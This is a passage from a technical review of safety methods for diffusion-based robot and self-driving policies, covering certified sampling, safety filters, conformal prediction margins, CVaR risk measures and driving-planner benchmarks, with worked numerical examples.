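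Each safety check took 0.2 milliseconds and each new path about 5 milliseconds, so the filter can run a thousand times a second. Its main weakness is handling stationary obstacles. If someone leaves a box on the intended path, PACS can stop the robot but cannot steer it around the box. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work on replanning.

### CAST: choosing among certified samples

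A diffusion policy can often propose another route itself if it draws a new noise sample. CAST, a method introduced in *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026), uses this ability. At each decision, the policy generates eight action chunks. CAST simulates each chunk followed by a backup that holds position or brakes, and certifies the chunk if the robot stays far enough from the obstacle throughout. The required distance includes margins for errors in the predicted motion of the robot and the obstacle. The robot then executes the certified chunk that a learned critic rates most likely to complete the task.

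Even a completely wrong critic can't make a certified chunk unsafe, because it only ranks chunks that have already passed. Certified samples also stay close to what the policy would do. Choosing among eight samples makes any group of certified actions at most eight times as likely as it would be if the policy drew samples until one passed.

The table shows how often a simulated arm both moved a can to its target and satisfied a constraint that was absent from training.

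| Method | Moving obstacle | Limit on effort | Pillar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 34% | 0% | 17% |
| CBF filter (scaling for the effort limit) | 61% | 37% | 53% |
| First certified sample, no critic | 60% | 39% | 49% |
| Critic's favourite, then filter | 89% | 46% | 86% |
| CAST | 89% | 70% | 86% |

Certified sampling without a critic did no better than the filter, so most of CAST's advantage comes from the critic. The order matters under the effort limit, where the filter has to change the critic's top-rated action so much that the rating no longer applies. In the table, a CBF filter succeeded in 61 per cent of runs with a moving obstacle, slightly more than the unconstrained policy's 56 per cent, whereas the CBF filter in Römer and colleagues' experiments did poorly on the same kind of task. How much such a filter harms a policy evidently depends on the filter's design and on the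 obstacle.

CAST needs at least one certified sample. If a fraction $\beta$ of the policy's samples would be certified, the chance that at least one of eight is certified is $1-(1-\beta)^8$. This chance is 83 per cent for $\beta=0.2$, 34 per cent for $\beta=0.05$, and zero for any number of samples if the policy never proposes a safe action.

### Certified now, stuck later

In another simulation, a forbidden zone blocked one of two routes for a small vehicle. A chunk that starts along the blocked route can pass the check because the vehicle can still brake. A few decisions later, braking is the only certified choice left. CAST stopped short of the goal in 15 per cent of these runs. Drawing 1,024 samples instead of eight cut joint success from 81 to 14 per cent, because a large batch is more likely to contain a bad chunk that the critic overrates.

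An extended version, CAST-V, simulates what the policy would propose after each candidate chunk and estimates the probability of finding a certified sample at each of the next eight decisions. This test raised joint success to 99 per cent, but decisions took 10 to 50 times as long.

A vehicle that can stop at a dead end fails only its task, but a flying machine does not have that option. In a simulation with no-fly zones, a filter that edited a quadrotor's thrust kept it out of every zone but made it crash in 56 per cent of runs. The filter's constraint covered the zones but not the ability to keep flying. CAST-V raised joint success from the filter's 44 per cent to 93 per cent, but it relies on a high estimated probability of finding further safe samples, which is not a worst-case guarantee.

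Moroncelli and Roveda prove that a robot never violates the constraint if it executes only certified chunks and otherwise follows a maintained backup, provided that the obstacle is stationary, the predictions are exact and the backup is safe at the start. CAST's standard fallback is weaker because, when no sample passes the check, it may execute a filtered action that has not passed either. On the simulated nut-fitting task, violations occurred only in runs that included such an action, and in none of the 554 runs with only certified chunks.

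Against a moving obstacle, the guarantee covers the robot only until it has stopped and the certified backup period has ended. In a test with a crossing pedestrian, the robot used the braking backup from its last certified chunk, and all 50 contacts came after it had stopped. Whether that counts as safe depends on the setting, since a stationary robot arm may be harmless to walk into but a car that stops in the path of a lorry is still in danger.

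*Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (Chen, Ruan and Kingston, 2026) also searches for a better sample, but does so by adjusting the starting noise until the resulting actions satisfy the constraints. The search can stop once the actions the robot will execute before replanning are safe. It doesn't require a backup from the state those actions lead to, so the car in the earlier example could pass the test and still end up 20 metres from the obstacle at full speed.

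### What happens when an assumption is wrong

In the example of the hand near the robot arm, the check passed with 3 centimetres to spare, but a sensor delay of 20 milliseconds lets the hand move another 4 centimetres. If PACS includes the delay in its calculation, the check fails and the robot stops in time. If the real delay is longer than the engineer assumed, the check passes and contact is possible. The same happens if the hand moves at 3 metres per second, covering 60 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, or if a heavy load increases the arm's tracking error by 4 centimetres.

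A missed detection is worse than an inaccurate one. If a camera fails to detect a person partly hidden behind a shelf, PACS calculates no occupied space for that person. The proof assumes that the sensors locate everyone, so it does not apply here.

Some filters work directly from camera images. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes systems in which an encoder compresses the observation into a short code and the planner uses that code instead of the true state. If a safe state and an unsafe state produce the same code, a filter that uses only the code has to treat both as unsafe, or its guarantee fails in the unsafe one.

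A backup that looks safe can fail if the dynamics model is wrong. Suppose the car's filter assumes a dry road, but the road is wet and braking takes 40 metres instead of 25. The filter accepts the chunk 40 metres from the obstacle and brakes at 30 metres, as before, and the car hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second. To cover wet roads, the filter would have to reject any chunk that starts less than 50 metres from the obstacle, and to cover ice, any that starts less than 110 metres away. A larger disturbance set therefore makes the car brake earlier on every road, including dry ones.

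Simulating the backup once, as in *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding*, covers only one friction value. To cover a range of values, a filter has to compute the backup's reachable set, as PACS does for its stopping motion. The shielding proof also assumes that the system stays safe between time steps. In the parking tests, the steps were 0.25 seconds apart. A car at 20 metres per second would travel 5 metres in that time, enough to pass through a thin barrier between checks.

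Moroncelli and Roveda's guarantee for moving obstacles also requires that the obstacle ignore the robot. They set the margins by conformal prediction from recorded motions, which would no longer be representative if people reacted to the robot. Römer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming only limits on a person's speed and acceleration, which hold however the person reacts, but their filter must therefore allow for sudden movements that almost never happen.

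### Learned estimates of reachability

Some training methods use the word "reachability" for a number that a neural network estimates. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, train a network to predict

$$V(s)=\mathbb E\left[\gamma^{\tau}\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps until the first safety violation, $\gamma$ is a number below 1, and runs without a violation count as zero. The value is high if a violation is likely or close. During training, the method subtracts a multiple of this value from the reward, so the diffusion policy learns to keep away from states that tend to lead to violations.

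The probability of a violation can't be determined from this number alone, because the number also depends on when the violation would occur. With $\gamma=0.9$, a violation that is certain to happen in ten steps has the value 0.35, and so does a 35 per cent chance of an immediate one. The network also learns from old data, some of it produced by earlier versions of the policy, so its estimate may not match the current policy.

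The method aims to limit violations, not eliminate them. It strengthens the penalty when the recent total cost per run exceeds a budget and weakens it when the cost is lower. In the experiments, the budget was 25 and each unsafe time step added 1 to the cost, so the target allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per run. On two tasks that involve moving in a circle, the method achieved higher rewards and fewer violations than all the others in the comparison, although other methods did better on two of the walking tasks. Simsir and colleagues state that their estimate is a learning signal, not a safety certificate.

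A learned estimate of a reachable set can be too large or too small, while a proved set can only be too large, as long as its assumptions hold. Manganaris and colleagues describe networks that approximate the full set of states from which a system can avoid failure under the worst disturbances. Such networks make larger systems tractable, since the computation needed for exact calculations on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. However, a low training error does not guarantee that the boundary of the set is in the right place.

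Nath and colleagues let a learned barrier function override a wheeled robot's controller whenever a command appeared unsafe. They had enforced the barrier condition only at sampled states during training, and 46.4 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe.

Learned estimates are less risky when they only rank actions that have passed a separate check. In one version of CAST, a network trained on logged runs replaces the slow simulation of future decisions. If the network's estimate is wrong, the robot may choose an action chunk that leads to a dead end, but that chunk has passed the check and its backup is still available.

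## Bounding the probability and severity of bad outcomes

The proofs behind safety filters assume limits on errors, such as how far a person can stray from a predicted path. Often nobody knows a firm limit, but engineers have records of past errors. Conformal prediction turns these records into a margin that holds with a chosen probability, which is how Moroncelli and Roveda set CAST's margins. This guarantee counts a light touch and a fatal crash equally as failures. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) also accounts for how bad the failures are.

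### From recorded errors to a margin

Suppose a car predicts a pedestrian's path over the next five seconds. An engineer records $N$ crossings and gives each a score, here the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any time. The margin is the $k$-th smallest score. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the standard rule for $k$:

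$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up, and $\alpha$ is the accepted probability that a new pedestrian strays further than the margin. With 19 crossings and $\alpha=0.1$, $k$ is 18, so the margin is the second-largest score. If the two largest scores are 0.9 and 1.2 metres, the car adds 0.9 metres to its usual clearance around every predicted position.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the recorded scores and the new one is equally likely. The new score is therefore equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ ranks, so the probability that it is among the $k$ smallest, called the coverage, is at least $k/(N+1)$, here 18/20 or 90 per cent. Independent cases from the same distribution are always exchangeable. The proof makes no assumption about how pedestrians move or how good the predictor is, so the guarantee holds even for a bad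 predictor, but with a larger margin.

### How much data a rare failure needs

If $k$ is larger than $N$, no recorded score is large enough and the margin is infinite, so the car may not drive at all. A finite margin requires

$$(N+1)(1-\alpha)\le N\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N\ge\frac1\alpha-1$$

The minimum number of cases is 9 for a failure level of 10 per cent, 999 for one in 1,000, and 999,999 for one in a million. With exactly that many cases, the margin is the largest error on record.

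The conformal guarantee also averages over the calibration data the engineer happened to collect. With 999 independent cases, the true failure probability is 0.1 per cent on average, but it exceeds 0.1 per cent for 37 per cent of possible calibration sets and 0.3 per cent for 5 per cent of them. This is a weaker guarantee than a bound of one in 1,000 from testing, which needs more data (2,995 trials without a failure).

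Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues obtain a stricter guarantee, which holds with confidence $1-\delta$ for the particular calibration set used, by replacing $\alpha$ with $\alpha-\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$. With 1,000 cases, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this moves the margin from about the 90th percentile of the scores to the 94th. The correction does not shrink with $\alpha$, so a level of one in a million would require about 1.5 trillion cases, compared with about three million for an exact binomial calculation.

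Coverage is also an average over the people the car meets. Suppose one pedestrian in 20 is a child, and children move much less predictably than adults. A margin with 95 per cent coverage could be large enough for every adult and too small for every child. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a guarantee is suited to deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but is less informative about a single action in a specific situation.

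### A threshold for a pouring robot

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) used conformal prediction on a real robot arm controlled by a diffusion policy. The policy tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or filled with rice, and it must not spill the rice. A learned model predicts the probability that the next action chunk will cause a spill, and a shield blocks the chunk if that probability reaches a threshold. When the model had only camera input, it predicted a probability below 20 per cent for more than half of the chunks that caused a spill.

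Kim and colleagues set the threshold from the predictions for 50 spills, aiming to let through at most 12 per cent of future spills. This puts the threshold at roughly the sixth-lowest prediction. They then ran each version 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

| Sensors | Threshold | Spills, full bottle | Pours allowed, empty bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 2% | 14% | 18% |
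| Camera and touch | 24% | 14% | 60% |

Seven spills in 50 runs (14 per cent) are compatible with the 12 per cent target. Calibration made both versions about equally safe, but the camera-only version blocked 82 per cent of harmless pours because it could not tell a full bottle from an empty one.

The calibration cases in this experiment are failures, so limiting missed spills to one in 1,000 would require at least 999 recorded spills. Collecting that many failures would be tedious with rice and infeasible with collisions, unless a simulator can supply them.

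### Reachable sets without known equations

Conformal prediction can also supply the error limits for a reachable set when the equations of motion are unknown. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to predict the machine's motion from data, then uses recorded runs to determine how far the true state may lie from the prediction at each step. If none of the resulting reachable sets touches the unsafe region, the starting state counts as verified.

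Let $\hat x$ be the verified fraction of $N$ random starting states. The theorem states that the probability of a safe run is at least

$$\left(\hat x-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

Ma and colleagues used 1,000 calibration runs, 2,000 new starting states, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. Even if every start passes, the lower bound on the probability of safety is only 83 per cent. If all 1,000 calibration runs were safe, counting failures in those runs alone would give a much tighter bound, with a failure probability of at most 0.3 per cent.

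The theorem also assumes that coverage holds from each starting state, whereas ordinary conformal prediction guarantees it only on average. Subtracting $\alpha$ from the first factor, instead of multiplying it by $1-\alpha$, removes this assumption and barely changes the result when most starting states pass.

The method is more useful for training, because it rewards policies whose sets stay clear of danger. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, its guarantee remained useful for at least 50 steps, while the guarantees for five other training methods became useless after 20. Two of those methods matched it on some quadcopter tasks, but only because their drones had learned to stay in place. All these policies were deterministic, so the experiments do not cover the randomness of a diffusion policy.

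### When the car changes how people walk

Exchangeability fails if the policy influences the data. For example, a pedestrian who crossed calmly in front of a slow car may jump back from a fast one. A new margin changes the car's path, which changes how pedestrians move and therefore the margin the car needs.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who moves away from the car and a predictor that ignores this reaction. They aimed for 90 per cent coverage, but coverage fell almost to zero when they calibrated the margin only once. When they recalibrated after every policy change without allowing for the next change, coverage was also close to zero in the early rounds but recovered once the policy settled.

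Their remedy requires a limit on how strongly people react. If changing the car's commands by one unit moves the pedestrian by at most $\beta$, the next margin must satisfy

$$r_{\text{new}}\ \ge\ q+\beta\,\lVert\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\rVert$$

where $q$ is the margin calibrated under the old policy. The new policy depends on the new margin, so the method also needs a limit on how fast the commands change with the margin. Multiplying this limit by $\beta$ gives a number $\kappa$, and if $q$ is smaller than the current margin $r$, the rule becomes

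$$r_{\text{new}}=\frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}$$

A simulation with six quadcopters started with a margin of 8 metres. The margin estimated from the data was 1.31 metres, but with $\kappa = 0.6$ the method reduced the margin only to 3.82 metres before collecting new data. After five rounds the margin was about 1 metre, and coverage had stayed above 90 per cent throughout.

The proof assumes that the first margin is safe and that the value of $\kappa$ is correct and below 1. The proof that the margins converge requires $\kappa$ below 1/3, so it does not apply to the quadcopter test, although the margins did settle in that test. The theory also treats a policy as a fixed sequence of commands, but a diffusion policy reacts to new observations and draws new noise, which makes the distance between two policies much harder to bound.

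### SafeDiffCon: weighting the old data

*From Uncertain to Safe* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeDiffCon, which accounts for a changed policy by reweighting the calibration cases. Its diffusion model generates a sequence of commands for a physical system and predicts how the system will respond. A safety score $s$ summarises the response and must not exceed a limit $s_0$. In one task, $s$ is the share of smoke that enters a forbidden region and $s_0$ is 0.1.

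The conformal score is the error in the predicted $s$. As in importance sampling, each calibration case gets a ratio of probability densities as its weight, here the density under the new model divided by the density in the calibration data. Cases that resemble the new model's output therefore count more. The threshold $Q$ is the error that a weighted fraction $1-\alpha$ of the cases does not exceed. Training and sampling then penalise

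$$\max(s+Q-s_0,\;0)$$

If $Q$ is 0.03, for example, the target is a predicted smoke share of at most 0.07. Hu and colleagues tested this on Burgers' equation (a simple model of fluid flow), on smoke and on a simulated fusion reactor. The table gives the share of unsafe runs.

| Task | Training data | Plain imitation | SafeDiffCon without $Q$ | SafeDiffCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation | 90% | 38% | 30% | 0% |
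| Smoke | 53% | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Fusion reactor | 71% | 42% | 28% | 0% |

The margin clearly matters, but it also reduces performance. SafeDiffCon sent 35 per cent of the smoke to the target, while three methods that broke the safety limit sent about 70 per cent. The Burgers' equation experiment had 50 test cases, so the zero in the table is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8 per cent.

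A theorem guarantees coverage of $1-\alpha$ if the calibration cases are independent of the new ones. But SafeDiffCon uses $Q$ to train the model and recomputes $Q$ from the same calibration data as the model changes, even during the final adjustment to each task. The commands it generates therefore depend on the calibration data, so the theorem does not apply to them. Freezing the model and calibrating it on fresh cases would solve this problem.

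The weights are a second weakness. Hu and colleagues approximate them from the penalty and the control objective, assuming that the original model reproduced its data well. No weighting helps if the new model generates commands that could never occur in the calibration data. The theorem needs a condition to exclude this case, but the paper states it in reverse.

### Conformal Policy Control: limiting the change

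Even exact weights would not make it safe to compare many candidate policies and pick the boldest one that appears acceptable. That choice favours candidates whose estimated risk is too low by chance. Prinster and colleagues avoid this bias by calibrating how far a new policy $\pi$ may move from a policy $\pi_0$ that is already safe enough. They cap the probability of each action $a$ in situation $x$:

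$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \min\big(\pi(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big)$$

Suppose the safe policy overtakes a slow lorry in 1 per cent of cases and the new one in 60 per cent. With $\beta=10$, the cap reduces the probability of overtaking from 0.6 to 0.1 and leaves the probability of waiting at 0.4. Rescaling these to add up to one gives a 20 per cent chance of overtaking. With $\beta=0.1$, the chance is 1 per cent, the same as under the safe policy.

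The method starts with a small $\beta$ and raises it until a weighted estimate of the risk, which assumes the largest possible loss for the next case, would exceed the target $\alpha$. If losses lie between 0 and $B$, the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much $\beta$ changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case is replaced by another. For $\alpha=0.1$, $B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the guaranteed limit is 0.145.

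In an experiment on choosing training data, the method kept constraint violations at the target of 20 per cent. In another, a language model proposed sequences in a task modelled on protein design. Without risk control, more than 80 per cent of its proposals eventually broke the constraints. Moderate limits on the risk slightly improved the sequences, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

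This method would be difficult to apply to a diffusion policy in closed loop. It needs the probability density of each action, which a denoising sampler does not provide directly. Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating densities in such cases, but the proof assumes exact ones. The proof also assumes that situations keep coming from the same distribution, whereas a robot's action changes what it observes next. Treating a whole run as one action would avoid that assumption, but small changes would then multiply across steps, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps would become about 13,800 for the run.

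### Rare but severe losses

One way to calculate CVaR, the average loss in the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes, is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(\ell)=\min_c\left\{c+\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E\big[\max(\ell-c,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

A policy that always has a loss of 1 has the same mean loss as one that has a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.001 and no loss otherwise.

| Outcomes averaged | Constant loss of 1 | Loss of 1,000 with probability 0.001 |
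|---|---|---|
| All (the mean) | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 10% | 1 | 10 |
| Worst 5% | 1 | 20 |
| Worst 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |

In the worst 5 per cent of the second policy's outcomes, 0.1 percentage points have a loss of 1,000 and 4.9 have no loss, so the average loss is 20. Value at risk, a related measure, gives only the loss at the boundary of the worst 5 per cent. That loss is 0 for the second policy and 1 for the first, so value at risk ranks the dangerous policy as better.

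CVaR is sensitive to rare, large losses, which makes it useful but also hard to measure. The chance that 100 trials of the second policy contain no large loss is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90 per cent, and the estimated CVaR is then 0. If one large loss occurs, the average of the worst five trials is 200. An estimate from 100 trials is therefore either 0 or at least 200, and never the true value of 20.

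### Diffusion policies that avoid estimated risk

UDAC, a method from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Uncertainty-aware Distributional Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trains a policy to do well in bad cases. A diffusion model first learns the behaviour recorded in a log. UDAC draws an action $b$ from this model and adds a learned correction $\xi$:

$$a=b+\lambda\,\xi(s,b)$$

A critic network estimates the distribution of future reward, and training adjusts $\xi$ to raise the average of the worst tenth of that distribution. The factor $\lambda$ was 0.25 in most of the locomotion tests. A value near zero makes the policy copy the logged behavior, including its risks, while a value near one makes the policy too sensitive to the critic's errors.

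*RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) instead applies the risk measure during denoising. Its critic predicts the distribution of rewards for a partly denoised plan, and each step pushes the plan towards a higher average reward in the worst cases. A user can change how cautious the planner is without retraining it. On a simulated running robot with expert training data, guidance by the worst 5 per cent of predicted rewards gave an average reward of 826 in the worst tenth of episodes and 1,361 overall. With guidance by the worst 20 per cent, the worst-tenth average was 742 and the overall average was 1,463.

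In the task used to test both methods, a simulated four-legged robot must reach a goal quickly, but the direct route crosses a risky region. The table compares the two methods with Diffusion-QL, Wang and colleagues' method, which maximises expected reward. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better. Violations are time steps spent inside the risky region.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean reward, worst tenth | Violations |
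|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-QL | −893 | −1,884 | 1,902 |
| UDAC | −393 | −599 | 292 |
| RS-Diffuser | −365 | −574 | 269 |

Taking risk into account cut violations by about 85 per cent, but the robot still entered the region. On an easier version with a moving point, both methods avoided the region completely. The small advantage of RS-Diffuser over UDAC is less certain. The violation counts varied by about 20 between training runs, and Gong's figures for UDAC are identical to those in Chen and colleagues' paper, so the two methods probably weren't tested side by side.

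*LRT-Diffusion* (2025) uses a statistical test to decide how strongly to steer the denoising. One part of its network predicts actions without considering the state, and another part takes the state into account. At each denoising step, the method adds up the evidence for the state-dependent prediction as a log-likelihood ratio. For two Gaussian predictions with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$, a sample $A$ contributes

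$$\frac{\lVert A-\mu_0\rVert^2-\lVert A-\mu_1\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The sampler follows the state-dependent prediction more closely as this sum rises above a threshold. Calibration sets the threshold so that samples from the other prediction exceed it with at most a chosen probability. Choosing 5 per cent, for example, limits the probability of these false alarms, but it does not limit the probability of a collision to 5 per cent. On simulated locomotion tasks, the method balanced earning reward and staying close to the data better than reward guidance did.

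### From an estimated risk to a proved bound

UDAC and RS-Diffuser minimise a critic's estimate of the risk, and that estimate can be wrong where accuracy matters most. If no robot in the log slipped on ice, the data give the critic no basis for predicting a slip. The tests would not reliably reveal such an error either. They run 100 episodes for each of five training runs, and a failure that occurs once in 1,000 episodes has a 61 per cent chance of never appearing in those 500.

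A bound on the true CVaR requires a frozen policy, new independent runs under the conditions of use, and a known limit on the loss. Suppose 100 such runs have no loss, and no loss can exceed 1,000. With 95 per cent confidence, the probability of any loss is at most 2.95 per cent, and therefore

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}\le\frac{0.0295\times1000}{0.05}=590$$

The estimate from the same runs is 0. Lowering the proved bound to 20 would take 2,995 runs without a loss. If the largest possible loss is unknown, no number of runs gives a finite bound without further assumptions, since the data could still miss a rarer and larger loss.

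### CVaR as a limited worst case

CVaR also has a second, equivalent definition, as the highest expected loss that an adversary could cause by changing the probabilities of outcomes within a limit:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(\ell)=\max_{w}\ \mathbb E[w\,\ell]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le w\le\frac1\tau,\;\;\mathbb E[w]=1$$

The weight $w$ is how many times more likely each outcome becomes. For the worst 5 per cent, it can be at most 20. In the earlier example, the adversary raises the probability of the large loss from 0.001 to 0.02, and the expected loss becomes 20, the same value as before. A proved bound on CVaR therefore also bounds the expected loss under every distribution within this limit.

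*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds its method, AD-RRL, on this connection. A diffusion model generates trajectories, and guidance steers it towards those with low rewards. Training the policy on these trajectories in effect optimises the CVaR of its total reward. The diffusion model stands in for the environment during training, so the policy need not be a diffusion policy. On standard simulated benchmarks, the trained policies were more robust than those of earlier methods. As with UDAC, training improves an estimate but does not prove a bound, because the diffusion model may generate the wrong low-reward trajectories.

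The limit on $w$ excludes any outcome that has zero probability under the original distribution, since 20 times zero is zero. If the distribution comes from a simulator without ice, its CVaR does not cover ice at any level $\tau$. The limit also excludes increases in probability beyond a factor of 20. If the loss of 1,000 becomes 50 times as likely in winter, the expected loss is 50, which exceeds the 5 per cent CVaR of 20.

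Even a modest change can exceed the limit if it persists throughout a run. If the quadcopter meets a random gust at each of 100 steps, and the chance of a gust towards the obstacle rises from 50 to 60 per cent, runs with 63 or more such gusts become over 20 times as likely. About 30 per cent of runs now have that many, so the 5 per cent CVaR does not cover the new wind. It offers even less protection against a steady wind towards the obstacle. Under the original wind, that sequence of gusts has a probability of about one in $10^{30}$, and the adversary can make it at most 20 times as likely.

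## Autonomous driving

A diffusion planner is one part of a self-driving car. Other software locates the road and other vehicles, chooses among the planner's plans, and turns the chosen plan into steering and braking. The car can collide even when the planner generates an excellent plan, because it may execute a different one or fail to detect a person in its way.

### From sensors to steering

Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ExecDiffuser*, describe a planner that repeats these steps ten times a second:

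1. The planner receives the movements of nearby road users over the last two seconds, the map and the route.
2. A diffusion model generates two, four or eight candidate trajectories, depending on the scene. Each covers the next eight seconds and takes 25 denoising steps.
3. A small network predicts how the other road users will move. A check then rejects every candidate that leaves the drivable area or would soon hit one of them.
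4. A learned scorer chooses one of the remaining candidates, taking the previous plan into account so that the car does not keep changing its mind.
5. A controller follows the chosen trajectory until the next cycle replaces it.

If the check rejects every candidate, the car carries out a fixed fallback manoeuvre with limited jerk. A full cycle takes about 60 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, so it finishes before the next one is due. The car executes only the first eightieth of each trajectory.

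The check in step 3 is weaker than the safety filters described earlier because it relies on predicted positions, enlarged for uncertainty, and doesn't verify that the car could still stop safely after executing the candidate.

### What the benchmarks measure

Three benchmarks dominate the research on these planners. They differ in whether the planner has to live with the consequences of its decisions.

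| Benchmark | What the planner does | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, non-reactive | Drives a simulated car through recorded scenes | Repeats its recorded movements |
| nuPlan, reactive | Drives a simulated car through recorded scenes | Responds to the car |
| NAVSIM | Produces single plans from recorded moments | Repeats its recorded movements |
| Bench2Drive | Drives 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator | Simulated, and can respond to the car |

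In non-reactive traffic, recorded vehicles do not respond to the planner's car. One may hit it from behind if it brakes where the original driver did not, and none will brake if it cuts in. NAVSIM also takes the planner's next observation from the recording, whatever the planner chose, so its score does not measure how errors compound in closed loop.

nuPlan and NAVSIM combine collisions, time to collision, staying on the road, comfort and progress into a score out of 100. On a standard nuPlan test set, ExecDiffuser scored 92.4 in non-reactive traffic and 87.1 in reactive traffic. It scored 92.6 on NAVSIM. On InterPlan, a benchmark of unusual interactions, it scored only 38.4, although this was the best result of the three planners that Pei and colleagues ran themselves.

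Older methods sometimes outperform diffusion. PDM-Closed, a planner based on hand-written rules, has a published score of 92.1 on the same reactive test, five points above ExecDiffuser. On a harder set with non-reactive traffic, ExecDiffuser scores 79.1 and PDM-Closed scores 65.1.

### Good candidates that the car does not choose

Pei and colleagues measured how much a planner loses by choosing the wrong candidate. They copied each simulated situation, let the car follow every candidate for eight seconds without replanning, and scored the results. If $J(\tau)$ is the score of trajectory $\tau$, the loss is

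$$\max_k J(\tau_k)-J(\tau_{\text{chosen}})$$

When the scorer was trained only to imitate human drivers, a better diffusion model widened the gap between the best available candidate plan and the chosen one. The best candidate's score rose from 90.33 to 91.36, while the chosen candidate's score fell from 89.82 to 89.64. The average loss therefore more than tripled, from 0.51 to 1.72 points.

ExecDiffuser's own scorer also accounts for predicted conflicts, progress and the previous plan. With the final diffusion model, it chose the best candidate 87 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the imitation scorer, and cut the average loss from 2.50 to 0.62 points.

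Replanning does not fully undo a bad choice. In another experiment, the car had to follow its first choice for four seconds, and then the same complete planner took over in every run. The car collided in 0.68 per cent of runs that began with the imitation scorer's choice and in 0.26 per cent of those that began with ExecDiffuser's.

Choosing well among the candidate plans does not help if the safety check accepts a dangerous one. The rate of wrongly accepted plans was 2.70 per cent across all test situations and 5.14 per cent at intersections where something blocked the view. At those intersections, 14.4 per cent of the wrongly accepted plans came within one second of a collision. The intersection figures come from 906 planning states from five training runs on the same scenes, so they are less certain than the decimals suggest.

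Allowing for uncertainty in the predictions reduced the overall rate from 3.50 to 2.70 per cent but raised the rate of wrongly rejected plans from 3.40 to 4.00 per cent. It cannot help when the sensors miss a pedestrian, because the prediction does not include that person.

The fallback has the same weakness. It started in 87.6 per cent of the cases that required it, and the missed cases made up 0.09 per cent of all planning cycles. At ten cycles a second, this averages about one missed cycle every two minutes, though misses probably come in clusters. None of them led to a collision in the tests. Pei and colleagues state that the fallback is neither a guarantee nor a formal verification.

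### BridgeGuard: a correction during denoising

*BridgeGuard* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to make the candidates themselves safer. A perception network turns camera images and laser measurements into a map-like view from above. A second network uses this view to estimate how far a position would intrude into an obstacle at a given time. At each denoising step, the method fits a smooth curve to the planned path and shifts the curve away from the predicted obstacles.

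Qiu and colleagues added this correction to two existing diffusion planners without retraining them. Bench2Drive's driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other violations.

| Planner | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 80.79 | 58.18% |
| DiffusionDrive with BridgeGuard | 90.46 | 74.09% |
| BridgeDrive | 87.99 | 74.99% |
| BridgeDrive with BridgeGuard | 90.88 | 76.36% |

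With BridgeGuard, the weaker planner succeeded on about 35 more of the 220 routes, and the stronger one succeeded on three more. In repeated runs with the same training setup, the stronger planner's average success rate was 75.23 per cent, almost the same as without BridgeGuard, but its driving score was still higher. Training on a different data set, LEAD, brought the success rate to 89.78 per cent.

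BridgeGuard also comes with a proof, but for an idealised version in which denoising is continuous, the distances to obstacles are exact, and the correction grows without limit towards the end. Under several further conditions, this version produces a safe trajectory with probability one. The program that drives the simulated car uses learned distances, a limited correction and a finite number of steps, and it can move the path only by changing three coefficients of a curve. Qiu and colleagues state that the guarantee does not directly extend to this program.

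One of the conditions is that the correction stays strong wherever a plan is unsafe. BridgeGuard represents an obstacle with half-length $a$ and half-width $b$ by the region where

$$\Gamma=\left(\frac{x}{a}\right)^8+\left(\frac{y}{b}\right)^8-1<0$$

and pushes a waypoint along the gradient of $\arctan(-\Gamma)$. On the obstacle's long axis, the push halfway between the centre and the edge is 255 times weaker than at the edge. A waypoint deep inside another car therefore barely moves, a limitation that Qiu and colleagues acknowledge.

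The correction also leaves the target speed unchanged, so it can steer around an obstacle but cannot brake for it. PC-Diffuser can brake but cannot steer away from its planned path. BridgeGuard evaluates safety only half a second ahead. At 14 metres per second, a car travels 7 metres in that time but needs 12 metres to stop under full braking on a dry road.

### A pedestrian behind a parked van

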